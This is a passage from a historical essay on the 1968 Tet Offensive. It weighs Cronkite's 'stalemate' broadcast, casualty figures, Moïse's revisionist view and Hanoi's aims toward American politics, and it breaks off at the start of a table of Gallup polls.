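Walter Cronkite, the CBS anchorman, at first reported Tet as an enemy defeat. He interviewed Westmoreland in Saigon on 13 February. In a film broadcast the next evening, he said that the Viet Cong had "suffered a military defeat" and that the South Vietnamese army had done better than its keenest supporters expected. He changed his mind after more than a week in the country. He saw in Hue that the communist forces were much stronger than Westmoreland had told him.

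Cronkite's special report went out on 27 February. Moïse says it ran for half an hour, while Delli Carpini says an hour. Cronkite told viewers that the attacks on the cities had failed, as the border battles had before them, and that the enemy seemed ready to try a third phase. He called the offensive a draw. At the end he gave his own opinion, which was unusual for him. He said that the optimists had been wrong before, but that it would be unreasonable to think the United States was on the edge of defeat. To say that it was "mired in stalemate" seemed "the only realistic, yet unsatisfactory, conclusion". He argued that the enemy could match any escalation, so the way out was to negotiate, not as victors but as honourable people who had kept their pledge to defend democracy. On 4 March he added that the communists plainly could not win the offensive on the battlefield.

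In the famous story, Johnson watched the programme, turned to his aides and said, "If I've lost Cronkite, I've lost Middle America." A month later he announced that he would not seek re-election. W. Joseph Campbell, who studies media myths, doubts almost all of this. *Getting It Wrong* (Campbell, 2010) argues that Johnson could not have reacted this way because he did not see the programme when it aired. Campbell says he was in Austin, Texas, joking at Governor John Connally's 51st birthday party. The wording of the remark also varies, and in some versions Johnson has lost "the war" or "the American people". Campbell adds that Johnson still sounded hawkish afterwards, which does not fit a man who had just given up on his policy.

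*Walter Cronkite and Lyndon Johnson*, a blog post, reports that the CBS correspondent Bob Schieffer accepted that Johnson missed the broadcast but maintained, citing one of the president's aides, that he did make the remark. Johnson could have heard about the programme later and said something like it. Campbell's evidence rules out the story that he said it while watching, but it can't prove that he never said it.

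There is little sign that Cronkite's broadcast changed anything. Campbell rightly calls Cronkite's word "stalemate" unoriginal. The New York Times had put that judgement on its front page in August 1967, and a CBS correspondent had repeated it on Cronkite's evening news the next day. General Wheeler's request for more troops was already forcing a review of policy at the end of February. Cronkite's standing as "the most trusted man in America" also owes something to hindsight. In Reason's *Walter Cronkite wasn't the Most Trusted Man in America?*, Campbell says the label came from a 1972 survey that compared Cronkite with politicians rather than with other newsmen.

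### The photograph of the execution

Eddie Adams's photograph of the Saigon police chief shooting a prisoner appeared on front pages around the world and has become one of the most reproduced images in history. NBC and ABC also showed film of the killing. Delli Carpini estimates that 20 million Americans saw the film and calls its impact "devastating", because nothing had prepared them for such an act by their own side. He does not measure that impact. Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, saw the shooting differently and thought the police chief might be one of the heroes of the battle.

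Althaus looked for an effect of the execution picture in Gallup's long series on support for the war. Support fell more or less steadily from late 1965 to late 1969, and he found no change in that trend that he could connect with the execution. A large and lasting shift in opinion is therefore unlikely, but a small one could have occurred, because the polls were too far apart to separate the picture's effect from that of the month's casualties and other news. The polls also could not show whether the picture made people who already disliked the war more determined to end it, or whether it affected officials.

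### Whether a harder push would have won

In early 1967, according to Braestrup, Westmoreland privately proposed to cut the Ho Chi Minh Trail, attack the enemy's sanctuaries in Laos and Cambodia, and send a force into North Vietnam. He later wrote that he had held on to Khe Sanh as a base for crossing into Laos. Johnson never took up the plan. Braestrup thought the president was fighting as if Vietnam were an island, and that the February 1968 request for some 206,000 men reused an old number.

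The plan made sense because attrition could not work while Hanoi was free to rest its troops across the border and replace its losses. Alsop discovered soon after Tet that North Vietnamese soldiers were filling the gaps in Viet Cong units, so blocking the trail would probably have hurt those units more than before. Moïse writes that by the last months of 1968 the communists badly needed a rest and Saigon was recovering many of the villages it had lost. The public might also have accepted a wider war for a time. History News Network's *Did Public Opinion Really Shift After Tet?* (2005) cites a February 1968 survey in which 53 percent favoured stronger military action even at the risk of a clash with the Soviet Union or China.

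The enemy was not as close to collapse in the spring of 1968 as Westmoreland supposed. From 28 January to 22 June, the fighting killed an average of 403 Americans a week, about 8,500 in all. In February 1969 the communists attacked again, and 453 Americans died in one week. The weakness that Moïse describes came after months of such fighting, so a quick attack in March 1968 could not have exploited it.

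The closest thing to a test of Westmoreland's plan came in February 1971, when some 22,000 of South Vietnam's best troops crossed into Laos to cut the trail. About 40,000 North Vietnamese counter-attacked. The South Vietnamese reached the road junction at Sepone, found the town abandoned, and were back across the border by late March. Wyatt puts their casualties at 25 to 50 percent, despite massive American air support. Supporters of the plan can fairly reply that American divisions would have done better and that Hanoi had three more years to prepare, but the operation still shows how hard Hanoi would fight for the trail.

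Johnson also worried that China or the Soviet Union would enter the war. China had entered the Korean War in 1950, when American troops approached its border. In 1972 Nixon mined the port of Haiphong, which Johnson had thought too dangerous, and neither power entered the war. This suggests Johnson was too cautious about mining, though Nixon had visited Beijing three months earlier. It is weaker evidence about an invasion, which would have threatened North Vietnam's survival.

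Hallin, citing the Pentagon Papers, says that policymakers themselves had concluded that they could not win at a reasonable cost, whatever the press or the public thought. They could have been wrong, but they had access to the secret reporting and strong political reasons to want a victory. After cutting the trail, American troops would also have had to hold the ground in Laos for as long as Hanoi kept trying to reopen the route. Westmoreland's supporters offer little evidence that Hanoi would have stopped trying before Americans tired of the war.

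## The view that both the defeat and the political victory are exaggerated

Most writers on Tet, including those who blame the press, agree that the communist forces suffered a military disaster and that Washington then gave up on winning. Edwin Moïse, a historian at Clemson University, thinks they overstate both points. In *The myths of Tet*, Moïse (2017) starts from the usual account that the attackers failed to take the cities and suffered very heavy losses, yet gained politically. In History News Network's *What You Know About the Tet Offensive May Not Be Quite Right*, he calls this account "basically correct" but says that people often wildly exaggerate both the defeat and the political gain.

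He also thinks that exaggerating the defeat led writers to exaggerate the political victory. If Tet had destroyed the Viet Cong, the Americans and the South Vietnamese should have gone on to win. To explain why they didn't, writers had to suppose that the United States lost its will to fight and let a beaten enemy recover.

### How long the heavy fighting lasted

Westmoreland later claimed that the fighting was over in "two or three days" almost everywhere except Hue and the outskirts of Saigon. In a book chapter, *The myths of the Tet Offensive*, Moïse checks this claim against weekly American deaths. Unusually heavy combat lasted 21 weeks, until 22 June, and deaths in every one of those weeks were well above the pre-Tet average. In two-thirds of them, more Americans died than in any week before Tet. The eight worst weeks ran from 11 February to 9 March and from 5 May to 1 June. The first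 two weeks of the offensive rank ninth and tenth, although a lag in recording deaths makes the opening week look milder than it was.

Moïse suggests two reasons for this. Many communist units had little time to plan and fought in places they barely knew, so they probably lost more men than they killed. Others slipped past the big American bases to attack towns guarded by the South Vietnamese army, which is why South Vietnamese deaths peaked more sharply in February than American deaths did.

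The fighting continued because the communist leaders wanted it to. On 21 February the leaders of the Central Office for South Vietnam, Hanoi's headquarters in the South, concluded that Saigon's army was still falling apart and that they should keep up the pressure. They advised against large attacks on the cities for the time being, which may be why Oberdorfer and Braestrup described the decision as a pullback. But they also told their units to besiege the cities, harass them every night and destroy most of the district and provincial capitals wherever conditions allowed. In the two weeks from 25 February, 1,051 Americans died in action, more than in any earlier two-week period of the war. Moïse accepts that the communists suffered a military disaster, but he says it took months and thinks their misplaced optimism turned what had been a defeat into a disaster.

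Westmoreland compared Tet to the Battle of the Bulge, Germany's last great attack in the west, in December 1944. Germany collapsed within five months, but the communist forces in Vietnam killed an average of 1,057 Americans a month in the first half of 1969, up from 782 a month in 1967.

American deaths are an imperfect measure of communist strength, because they also depended on how aggressively the Americans fought. In October 1968 Johnson ordered General Abrams to "follow the enemy in relentless pursuit". In 1969 Nixon told his commanders to hold down casualties by fighting less aggressively on the ground. Some of the rise and fall in deaths therefore reflects orders from Washington. Even so, an enemy close to collapse could hardly have killed so many Americans for so long.

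### What the attackers lost

MACV eventually put enemy deaths from 31 January to 29 February at 45,000, higher than the 37,000 given in some histories. General Phillip Davidson, its intelligence chief, later divided these into 19,000 members of regular combat units, 12,000 guerrillas, 4,000 support troops, 5,000 political cadres and 5,000 civilians. The first three groups total 35,000, or about 14 percent of communist military strength in the South by MACV's later, corrected estimate. That excludes 5,800 prisoners and all the wounded, whom the Americans did not try to count. The losses were terrible for one month, but they fell far short of destroying the communist forces.

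Colonel Summers made the fighting look much more one-sided by comparing the figure of 45,000 Communist dead with 1,001 American dead. As Moïse points out, the American figure counts deaths only to 11 February, and well over 2,000 Americans had died by the end of the month. A later military historian misread Summers and gave 1,001 as the American death toll to the end of March, by which time more than 3,600 had died.

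A count attributed to the North Vietnamese army gives about the same number of dead as MACV, but for all three phases of the offensive. One version lists 45,267 killed, 61,267 wounded and 5,070 missing, which add up to 111,604, not the stated total of 111,179. Another version lists 44,842 killed, which makes the total correct, so 45,267 is probably a mistake, though the difference is too small to matter here. *Hanoi’s Politburo at War, 1969–1975* (Nguyen and Asselin, 2024) gives a slightly lower figure of nearly 40,000 killed over the course of 1968.

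The American and North Vietnamese counts can't both be right. Even without the cadres and civilians, MACV's figure would leave only about 10,000 communist deaths for the seven months after February, which included the fighting in May, when more Americans died than in February. MACV may have counted too many, because it pressed its officers for high body counts and some of them made numbers up. But Moïse argues in *The War in Numbers* that real deaths no American saw at least roughly balanced the invented ones, because so many men died from bombing, shelling or disease. Hanoi may have missed deaths, since shattered units and part-time guerrillas could not easily report them. Neither count is good enough to show how badly Tet damaged the communist forces. Their condition afterwards is better evidence.

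### The Viet Cong after 1968

Westmoreland said the offensive left the Viet Cong "virtually destroyed as an effective force". American intelligence estimates from October 1968, which Moïse thinks are roughly right, show about 150,000 southerners still serving in Viet Cong units. They made up more than half of all communist military forces in the South and a little over a quarter of the regular combat troops. MACV had estimated about 159,000 in January but later admitted that its January figures were too low, so the real drop was probably larger.

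The Viet Cong were especially important in the Mekong Delta, the populous rice-growing region south-west of Saigon. In late 1968 they still did almost all the fighting against the US 9th Division there, and North Vietnamese troops did not play a major part until 1969.

Moïse also rejects the claim that Tet wiped out the Viet Cong's political and administrative network, which the Americans called the infrastructure. American intelligence put it at 84,700 people in January 1968, 83,000 in March and 81,700 in September. These estimates are weaker evidence than they look, because by Davidson's breakdown 5,000 cadres died in February alone, yet the March estimate is only 1,700 below January's. Either the Viet Cong replaced two-thirds of the dead within weeks or the estimates failed to keep up with the losses. New cadres would also have lacked their predecessors' experience and local contacts.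 Moïse himself says that where cadres came into the open to lead the uprising, they "suffered grievously".

There is good evidence that the offensive did the communists lasting damage. Nguyen and Asselin call the 1968 campaigns "a devastating military and psychological blow" to Hanoi's war effort that decimated the infrastructure. In their account, Hanoi suspended large operations in 1969, went back to ambushes and small raids, and lent northern soldiers to Viet Cong units that had not recovered. Asselin elsewhere calls Tet the communists' biggest military setback of the war. Recruitment in the lowlands of the far south also collapsed, from 16,000 new soldiers in 1968 to 100 in 1969, according to an official Vietnamese publication. In April 1969 the southern headquarters told its units that it would never again "risk our entire military force for just such an offensive".

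Most of this is compatible with Moïse's argument, because he agrees that the Viet Cong were very seriously weakened by 1969 but disputes that it happened in a few weeks at the start of 1968. Brush, in *The Significance Of Local Communist Forces In Post-Tet Vietnam*, reports a similar view from the historian Ngo Vinh Long, who thinks the first phase brought the Viet Cong large gains with fairly light losses. Eight battalions sent against Saigon from the south, for example, failed to break into the city but withdrew with few losses. Hanoi then ordered the second and third phases, which kept Viet Cong troops in forward positions under American fire until the autumn. When it finally pulled them back to Laos and Cambodia, it gave up populated areas without a fight, and the troops suffered heavy losses when they returned. Southern commanders remembered 1969 and 1970 as the hardest years of the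 war.

Long's explanation of the later losses is persuasive, but his example of light early losses comes from one part of the attack on Saigon. Moïse says the Viet Cong units that led the first assaults took terrible casualties.

Moïse's figures conflict with Nguyen and Asselin's account of early 1969. An average of 275 Americans died in combat each week from 23 February to 28 June, which is hard to reconcile with an army trying to avoid large American units. The retreat to small-scale war fits the second half of the year better for the Americans, but South Vietnamese combat deaths were higher in every month of 1969 and 1970 than in any month of 1966 or 1967.

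The Viet Cong lost a great deal of ground in the countryside. In American ratings, about 45 percent of the hamlets rated were under reasonable government control in January 1968, fewer that May, and about 81 percent by January 1970. But the officers who supplied the ratings had an interest in good results, and less than 4 percent of hamlets were in the top category, which meant the Viet Cong were essentially gone. The Viet Cong also lasted in the delta. By early 1973 they supplied only about one-sixth of communist combat troops nationwide, but according to Brush, local forces still made up more than 40 percent in the delta.

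### The war after Johnson's speech

On 31 March 1968 Johnson told Americans that he was "substantially reducing" the level of hostilities. Moïse says on History News Network that this was false. Johnson wanted to look as if he was doing everything possible to end the war, but he was still trying to win it. He sent more men and dropped more bombs.

| | Before or at the start of Tet | March 1968 | After the speech |
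|---|---|---|---|
| American troops in South Vietnam | 498,000 (end of January) | 515,000 | 537,000 (July) |
| Tons of bombs dropped on Indochina in a month | 83,000 (highest month) | 97,000 | More than 110,000 (every month from April to August) |
| Americans killed in action in a month | 782 (average for 1967) | 1,543 | 1,324 (average from April to August) |

The bombing cutback mostly moved the bombing elsewhere. Between the twelve months before Tet began and the twelve months after, the tonnage dropped fell by 15 percent in North Vietnam but rose by 64 percent in South Vietnam and 94 percent in southern Laos. Even in the North, the cutback was smaller than it sounded. Johnson said the bombing would continue only where enemy movements threatened allied forward positions. In *The Tet Offensive in Historical Perspective* (2018), a conference paper, Moïse notes that Johnson's orders at first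 allowed bombing more than 200 miles beyond those positions, much nearer to Hanoi than to the demilitarised zone. When this became public, Johnson moved the limit south to about halfway between Hanoi and the zone.

Eight of the twelve deadliest months for Americans in combat came after the speech. The American force did not reach its peak of 543,000 until April 1969. Nixon announced on 8 June 1969 that he would start bringing troops home, and the first significant cuts in troops and bombing came that August.

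All this is strong evidence that the United States did not stop fighting to win in the spring of 1968. Just after the battle for Hue, the debate inside the government was about how many more troops to send. Moïse cites Mark Bowden's book *Hue 1968*, which wrongly claims that after the battle Americans debated "only about how to leave".

### One shock or a year of combat

Moïse thinks "well over a year of mostly heavy combat" broke the American will. More than 1,000 Americans died in action in each of twelve of the eighteen months from January 1968 to June 1969, compared with only one month before 1968. He finds it remarkable that the United States held out so long. The Soviet Union later sent only about 115,000 troops to Afghanistan, a country on its border that mattered far more to its security than Vietnam did to America's.

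The timing supports him, since Nixon announced the withdrawals near the end of eighteen weeks of heavy fighting. But Nixon had been president for less than five months, and a new president could abandon the old policy more easily than Johnson, who had sent the troops. The casualty figures alone can't show how much of the change was due to the fighting and how much to the election.

The shock of Tet could also have limited the size of the American commitment, an effect that these figures would not show. General Wheeler's request in late February would have raised the force in Vietnam from about 506,000 to 732,000 by the end of the year. Johnson let it reach only 537,000, about a seventh of the increase Wheeler wanted, and called up only 24,500 reservists. A government can fight harder while refusing to enlarge its army beyond a certain size. More bombing is especially weak evidence of political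 will, because Johnson could order it without mobilising many reservists.

A ceiling would reconcile Moïse's figures with the common view that Tet was a turning point. Preston's *Introduction* to a Cambridge history of the war says that Tet triggered "the beginning of the end of American intervention". That can be true even if the end was slow and the worst fighting was still to come. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Lessons From the Tet Offensive* warns that Tet's impact is "easily overstated", since two-thirds of the Americans who died in Vietnam did so after it began, but also credits Tet with persuading Johnson to refuse the extra troops.

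But Tet probably did not create the ceiling on its own. The American force grew by about 201,000 in 1966, 100,000 in 1967 and 50,000 in 1968, so its growth had already halved in the year before the attacks and halved again in the year they took place. In 1965 Johnson had decided against a large call-up of reservists. He never drafted more than about 382,000 men in a year, while Harry Truman had drafted more than 430,000 in both 1951 and 1952, during the Korean War. Tet led to a request that Johnson could not meet without breaking these limits, and he chose to keep them.

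That choice made the long combat more damaging to the American side. After March 1968, Washington was unlikely to respond to another year of heavy losses by sending a much larger army, so each month of heavy losses was a stronger reason to leave.

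## Whether Hanoi meant to win in American politics

If Le Duan and his colleagues attacked the cities to change minds in America, the offensive was a clever way to shift the contest from the battlefield, where the Americans were stronger, to American politics, where they were weaker. If they attacked to win the war in Vietnam and misjudged their chances, Johnson's speech of 31 March was largely luck. Whom Hanoi wanted to influence and how it expected to succeed are separate questions. It could have aimed to break the American government's will without counting on American voters, or it could have aimed at the voters as well. Either way, it could have expected to succeed by winning battles, without imagining that a defeat would help.

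### Hanoi's strategy before the offensive

In a secret speech to the party's Central Committee in December 1965, Le Duan explained how he expected to beat a stronger enemy (Le Duan 1965, *Speech Given by Party First Secretary Le Duan to the 12th Plenum*). Rather than fight "right down to the last American soldier", the party's forces would fight until Saigon's army had mostly fallen apart and they had destroyed "an important portion of the American army". He expected this to shatter the American will and force Washington to accept Hanoi's conditions.

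This was already a plan to break political will by winning battles. Le Duan also called politics his side's most basic strength, because its cause was just, and he wanted Hanoi's diplomacy to "incite the anti-war struggle conducted by the American people". He made that remark while discussing how Hanoi should present its position on negotiations, and he did not suggest that American protesters could replace battlefield victories.

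Much of the speech concerned "fighting and talking", which meant negotiating while the war went on. Le Duan traced the idea to Nguyen Trai, a strategist in a fifteenth-century war against China's Ming dynasty, and to the communists in the Chinese civil war and in Korea. He said Hanoi would not negotiate until Saigon's army had disintegrated and the American will was broken, a decision so secret that the party had not told its allies. But he left room to start earlier if talks would restrain American military action, win sympathy abroad and hide Hanoi's intentions. According to the Wilson Center's *North Vietnam's "Talk-Fight" Strategy and the 1968 Peace Negotiations*, the Soviet Union encouraged Hanoi to negotiate, while China wanted a long guerrilla war and no talks.

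By January 1967 the Politburo was ready to use an offer of talks to put political pressure on Johnson. In *Secret North Vietnam Politburo Cable* (1967), from the Wilson Center Digital Archive, it told its southern headquarters that Hanoi would publicly offer to talk if the United States stopped bombing the North permanently and unconditionally. Hanoi had recently let in the American journalist Harrison Salisbury, and the Politburo thought his visit had greatly affected opinion. It wanted to intensify "the battle for public opinion" alongside the fighting in the South to make it harder for Johnson to escalate. It thought he would probably answer with conditions of his own, and that Hanoi would gain politically even if the bombing continued.

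In the same cable, the Politburo wanted its cadres to understand that the struggles on the battlefield would "actually be the decisive factor" and that this was only a diplomatic offensive. Hanoi's leaders therefore saw public opinion as part of the struggle a year before Tet, but they did not think it would decide the outcome.

At about this time the Central Committee held its 13th plenum, or full meeting, and passed Resolution 13, which called for an uprising to win "a decisive victory in the shortest possible time". *The Tet Offensive* dates the plenum to late 1966 in one passage and to April 1967 in another. January 1967 is more likely, because the Wilson Center dates the foreign minister's report to the plenum to 23 January, the same day as the cable. Pham Binh Minh (2018), in *Diplomacy in the 1968 Spring General Offensive and Uprising*, also gives January. Pham, who was Vietnam's foreign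 minister when he wrote, says the plenum gave diplomacy an active role but held that negotiators could win only what soldiers had already won.

### The argument over a decisive blow

Le Duan's main ally in the planning was General Nguyen Chi Thanh, who ran the southern headquarters and wanted a massive attack on the cities. *Domestic Politics in the Democratic Republic of Vietnam, 1963–1968* (2024), a chapter in the Cambridge history of the war, puts communist casualties in the South under their existing strategy at 222,000 from 1965 to 1967. Le Duan concluded that this kind of long war was not working. According to *The Tet Offensive*, he saw weaknesses on the other side in the South Vietnamese army's continuing problems and the first signs that American opinion was wavering.

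Vo Nguyen Giap, the defence minister and victor of Dien Bien Phu, opposed the plan for a great offensive in 1968. He thought it would come too early against an enemy with far more mobility and firepower, and that failure would set the revolution back years. He wanted to cripple the opposing forces first. Thanh called him old-fashioned and accused him of looking for answers in books. Ho Chi Minh also objected to the plan at a Politburo meeting in July 1967.

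Thanh died suddenly that month, apparently of a heart attack, and Van Tien Dung, the chief of the general staff, took over the planning. Pribbenow (2008), in *General Võ Nguyên Giáp and the Mysterious Evolution of the Plan*, argues that Hanoi wanted to open negotiations to exploit the American presidential election, and needed a military victory for leverage. When Giap failed to produce a workable plan, Le Duan and Dung pushed theirs through a reluctant Politburo. In this account, American politics mattered from the start, but Hanoi had to win the battle first.

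Le Duan used arrests as well as argument. Between July and December 1967, the security police arrested officials, journalists and officers in three waves, including several who had served on Giap's staff at Dien Bien Phu. Interrogators repeatedly asked about Giap's contacts with the Soviet embassy. Giap left for Hungary in October, officially for rest and kidney stone treatment, and returned only after the offensive had begun. Ho spent most of the autumn convalescing in China.

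*Domestic Politics in the Democratic Republic of Vietnam, 1963–1968* finds no evidence for the official charge that the prisoners had plotted a coup. It gives several likely motives for the arrests, including keeping the offensive secret, warning Moscow not to press for talks and settling old rivalries. Whatever the motive, the purge removed people who might have asked what would happen if the South Vietnamese army fought back. It even reached men who had helped prepare the offensive, including Le Trong Nghia, whom the police arrested, and Nguyen Van Vinh, who lost his posts. According to Asselin, party leaders gave the plan final approval in early January 1968, in Resolution 14.

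### How the uprising was supposed to work

In the party's theory, a general offensive combined with a general uprising was the third and last stage of a revolutionary war. The model was August 1945, when the Vietnamese communists launched insurrections in the cities instead of waiting to surround them from the countryside, the approach the Chinese communists had taken. Le Duan cited this in his 1965 speech as proof that the party did best when it made its own policy. Asselin says Le Duan expected a dramatic show of strength to embolden southerners, who would take to the streets once they saw that Saigon no longer controlled the cities. Some comrades warned that this was presumptuous, but he told them to have faith in the people.

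The CIA staff study *The Attitudes of North Vietnamese Leaders Toward Fighting and Negotiating* (1968), dated six days before Johnson's speech, used captured documents and prisoners' statements to infer what Hanoi intended to follow the attacks. The attackers would hold at least some cities and proclaim local governments or "alliances" there. These would join the National Liberation Front in a coalition government for the whole South, with communists in charge of defence, security, foreign affairs and the economy. The coalition would then negotiate an American withdrawal.

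The communists tried to carry this out. On 21 January the Politburo told its southern headquarters about plans for a new Alliance of National, Democratic and Peace Forces, and in the first days of fighting the attackers proclaimed alliances in Saigon and Hue. Hanoi's political plan for getting the Americans to leave thus depended on a change of government in Saigon rather than on American voters.

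This route failed because Dung's assumptions about the South were wrong. Saigon's army fought, and neither soldiers nor civilians turned on President Thieu or the Americans. In WGBH's *Major General Tran Do Describes the Objectives of the Tet Offensive* (1981), an American television interview, General Tran Do, a senior communist commander, said the attackers could not hold their targets long enough for the people to rise up. That is plausible for most towns, where anyone who joined the attackers risked sharing their defeat a day or two later. It does not explain Hue, where the communists held much of the city for more than three weeks without an uprising.

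Dung probably mistook the people's dislike of Thieu for readiness to fight him. Many townspeople may have felt no loyalty to the government and still preferred to stay indoors. The precedent of 1945 was also misleading. Japan had just surrendered and the French had not yet returned, so the communists could take the cities without first defeating an army determined to keep them. In 1968 they faced the South Vietnamese army and half a million Americans. The plan therefore depended above all on the collapse of Saigon's army, which Giap had wanted to bring about beforehand.

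The offensive even strengthened the South Vietnamese army in one respect. According to Asselin, the killings in Hue led to rumours that a communist victory would bring a bloodbath. Soldiers fought harder as a result, and volunteers came forward just as Saigon ordered a general mobilisation.

### What Hanoi expected to happen in America

Asselin argues that Hanoi wanted "an outright, unmitigated military victory" and not just a psychological one. *The Tet Offensive* quotes Tran Do's best-known remark, which supports Asselin. Tran Do said the effect on Americans "had not been our intention" but "turned out to be a fortunate result". In the WGBH interview, he said the first aim was to liberate the South during Tet. If that proved impossible, the attackers were to weaken the enemy's command and inflict heavy casualties, which would make later struggles easier.

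Other communist generals described the aims differently. Tran Van Tra, who commanded communist forces in the South, said they included breaking "the US will of aggression", toppling the Saigon government, and destroying most of its army and most of the American forces. Another general, whom *The Tet Offensive* quotes without naming, said the leaders wanted one decisive battle "to force LBJ to de-escalate the war". Hoang Anh Tuan gave a similar explanation in WGBH's *Interview with North Vietnamese General Anh Tuan* (1981).

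These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Tra listed breaking the American will last, after a series of military victories, so he may have seen it as their result. Tran Do may have been denying only that Hanoi set out to shock the American public. But all these men spoke years later, when they knew how the war had ended, and HistoryNet warns that such recollections are always politically biased. Tran Do also wrongly said that his side had occupied the American embassy. Evidence from before Johnson's speech is a better guide to what Hanoi intended.

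That evidence strongly suggests that Hanoi meant to break the American government's will. According to the CIA study, Hanoi's leaders had used "decisive victory" to mean breaking Washington's will since early 1966, and "final victory" to mean the American withdrawal and a communist-dominated coalition. Soon after the attacks began, a delegation from Hanoi told one communist official that the operation would count as a success only if it forced both Washington and what remained of the Saigon government to accept communist terms. The CIA analyst was probably wrong to think that Ho still dominated the Politburo, but he wrote before 31 March, so the speech that day could not have influenced his account of the plan. His account also fits what Le Duan had told the Central Committee in 1965. Even Asselin, who stresses the military aim, says that Hanoi's minimum objective was to show policymakers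 in Washington that they could never succeed in Vietnam.

Evidence that Hanoi aimed at voters is more mixed. Asselin says Le Duan understood the American political calendar and hoped to help whichever candidate would resist him least. The CIA's *VC/NVN Strategy for the TET General Offensive* (1968), a field report from Danang, records that the communists planned to put full pressure on the United States in 1968 because of the election. But the report rests on one source, questioned two weeks after the attacks, who also said Hanoi held almost 1,000 American pilots, far more than it did.

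Giap took a different view in an analysis published in September 1967. According to the CIA study, he was not counting on the 1968 election and had more hope that unrest among black Americans, or a second war elsewhere, would draw American troops out of Vietnam. Hanoi's military journal repeated in November that the election would not change American policy. The CIA analyst suspected that these statements were doctrine and that Hanoi privately hoped to exploit American opposition to the war. Giap was also losing the argument in Hanoi by then, so his article may not reflect Le Duan's views.

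The date of the attacks is weak evidence that Hanoi meant to influence American politics, because the planning took shape in 1967 and the next Tet holiday happened to fall in an election year. A general view of battle may have mattered more than the date. In *Tet Offensive 1968*, Arnold quotes a senior member of the Viet Cong who said that they had learned "to view battles as psychological events". Hanoi's leaders probably hoped that the offensive would turn more Americans against the war, but there is no good evidence that they relied on this.

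There is even less evidence that they expected a lost battle to do this. Their own example of breaking a great power's will was Dien Bien Phu, a battle they had won. On 11 February, after the attackers had lost most of the towns, Hanoi's army newspaper claimed a "marvelous victory" but told readers that the Americans were "basically stubborn" and would pour in more troops and money. The Danang source had also heard that the communists expected American reinforcements in the summer of 1968. They would not have predicted escalation if they had thought a failed attack would bring an offer of talks.

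Hanoi planned for a partial failure. If the cities held out, according to the Danang report, the communists would surround them, ruin their economy and take over the countryside that Saigon's troops had left. *Reconsidering the 1968 Tet Offensive* identifies a better position in later negotiations as Hanoi's minimum goal. But Hanoi's leaders expected to gain from pressure they could keep up in Vietnam, and they did not foresee that Americans would lose faith in the war after watching their own side drive the attackers out.

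### Talking while fighting

Hanoi was much better at exploiting the offensive's effect in America than at predicting it. On 31 March, Johnson offered talks but stopped only part of the bombing, while Hanoi had always demanded a complete halt. Its leaders believed he expected them to refuse, which would have let him claim credit for seeking peace. On 3 April they agreed to a meeting without dropping their demand, saying their representative would meet the Americans only to confirm that all the bombing would stop so that formal talks could begin.

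The Politburo explained its thinking in a cable to the southern headquarters that day (*Secret North Vietnam Politburo Cable*, 1968, Wilson Center Digital Archive). It credited the Tet victories, but also the primary elections, struggles among American leaders, American social and economic problems, and public opinion in America and abroad. It noted that Johnson was still sending troops and bombing as far north as the 20th parallel. Its diplomats were now to deepen the divisions in American politics and between Washington and Saigon. The cable is good evidence that Hanoi understood its opportunity within days of Johnson's speech, but it cannot show that anyone had planned for it.

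Hanoi then fought and negotiated at the same time. It proposed Paris as the site on 3 May, began the second wave of attacks on 5 May and opened the talks on 13 May. *Report Presented to the 15 Plenum of the Communist Party of Vietnam* (1968), also in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, explains that the talks were meant to win over public opinion, make it harder for Johnson to escalate and hide preparations for further attacks. They were also meant to steer the Americans towards a settlement once Hanoi had won its decisive victory. Its negotiators were to let the Americans believe that they could leave without losing face.

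This report, which the Central Committee heard on 29 August, is the clearest statement of what Hanoi thought it had gained. It calls American military losses since Tet tremendous and the political losses "even greater". Johnson and his generals had boasted of progress, then could not protect even their own embassy. In Hanoi's view, the world had learned that American resources were "not limitless".

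The report partly celebrated Hanoi's diplomacy, so its admissions are better evidence than its boasts. It says the talks had helped Johnson get his war budget and a 10 percent tax increase through Congress, and had reduced criticism of his policy. The American anti-war movement had "temporarily quieted down" after the talks began. Hanoi expected the movement to grow again before the election, but thought its effect would still be limited. The report also describes the fighting as a "military stalemate" and says Hanoi could not yet force a settlement on its own terms. Seven months after Tet, Hanoi's leaders did not believe they had won the war in American politics. They still expected the struggle in South Vietnam to decide what diplomats could achieve.

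Hanoi's leaders made more direct use of the election that autumn. According to the Wilson Center's summaries of later cables, the Politburo told its southern headquarters on 10 October that, because of the situation in the United States, it would seek an immediate agreement to end the bombing. Five days later it reported that it had dropped its opposition to Saigon taking part in the coming conference. Johnson announced the end of the bombing on 31 October, just before the vote. Pham counts the outcome as a success because the National Liberation Front also won a place at the talks, and because Thieu's objections to this divided him from Washington. Hanoi had to accept Saigon's participation, but the bombing halt gave it a military benefit that its soldiers had not been able to win.

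### Attacking again

If Hanoi's leaders had seen the shock in America as their main achievement, they could have pulled their troops back in March and kept most of their southern forces intact while they negotiated. Moïse thinks it would have been rational to withdraw as soon as it was clear that Saigon's army had not collapsed. The southern headquarters instead kept attacking, still expecting that collapse. Dung could only guess in January how the South Vietnamese would react, but he and Le Duan repeated the mistake in May, after they had seen them fight. In late August, with the third wave under way, the party was still preparing for a decisive victory.

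The later waves may have helped Hanoi in a way it did not intend. If Moïse is right that more than a year of heavy combat wore down American will, the May fighting contributed to that. But Hanoi's leaders were trying to bring down the Saigon government, and they lost many of the southern fighters they needed to do it.

Le Duan also seems to have drawn too general a lesson from 1968. According to Asselin, Tet's unforeseen effects in the United States encouraged him to try another great offensive in the next presidential election year, 1972. By then most American ground troops had gone home, so the attack could not cause nearly as many American casualties as in 1968. The offensive gained Hanoi some territory, and the Paris agreement left its troops in the South, but the attack did not turn American voters against Nixon, who won 49 of the 50 states in November 1972.

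By the final offensive in 1975, American forces had left and Hanoi was sure they would not return, "even if we offered them candy", as its prime minister, Pham Van Dong, put it. Van Tien Dung, who commanded the campaign against Saigon, had expected the South Vietnamese army to collapse in 1968. This time it did, and he took the city without a general uprising.

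## What changed American policy: voters, advisers or money

Hanoi's leaders saw several pressures behind Johnson's offer of talks. The effects of these pressures are hard to separate because most of them peaked in the same three weeks of March. Johnson may have given way to voters who had turned against the war, followed advisers who had lost confidence in it, or decided that the country could not afford a bigger one.

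### What the polls measured

Gallup asked Americans several questions about the war, and the answers changed by very different amounts. Gallup gives exact dates for its question on whether the war was a mistake. Digital History's *Public Opinion and the Vietnam War* compares approval of Johnson's handling of the war before and after Tet, without exact dates. Hagopian's *The “Frustrated Hawks,” Tet 1968, and the Transformation of American Politics* gives dates for most of the polls on hawks, who wanted to step up the fighting.

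| What Gallup asked | Answer shown | Before Tet | February 1968 | Spring 1968 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
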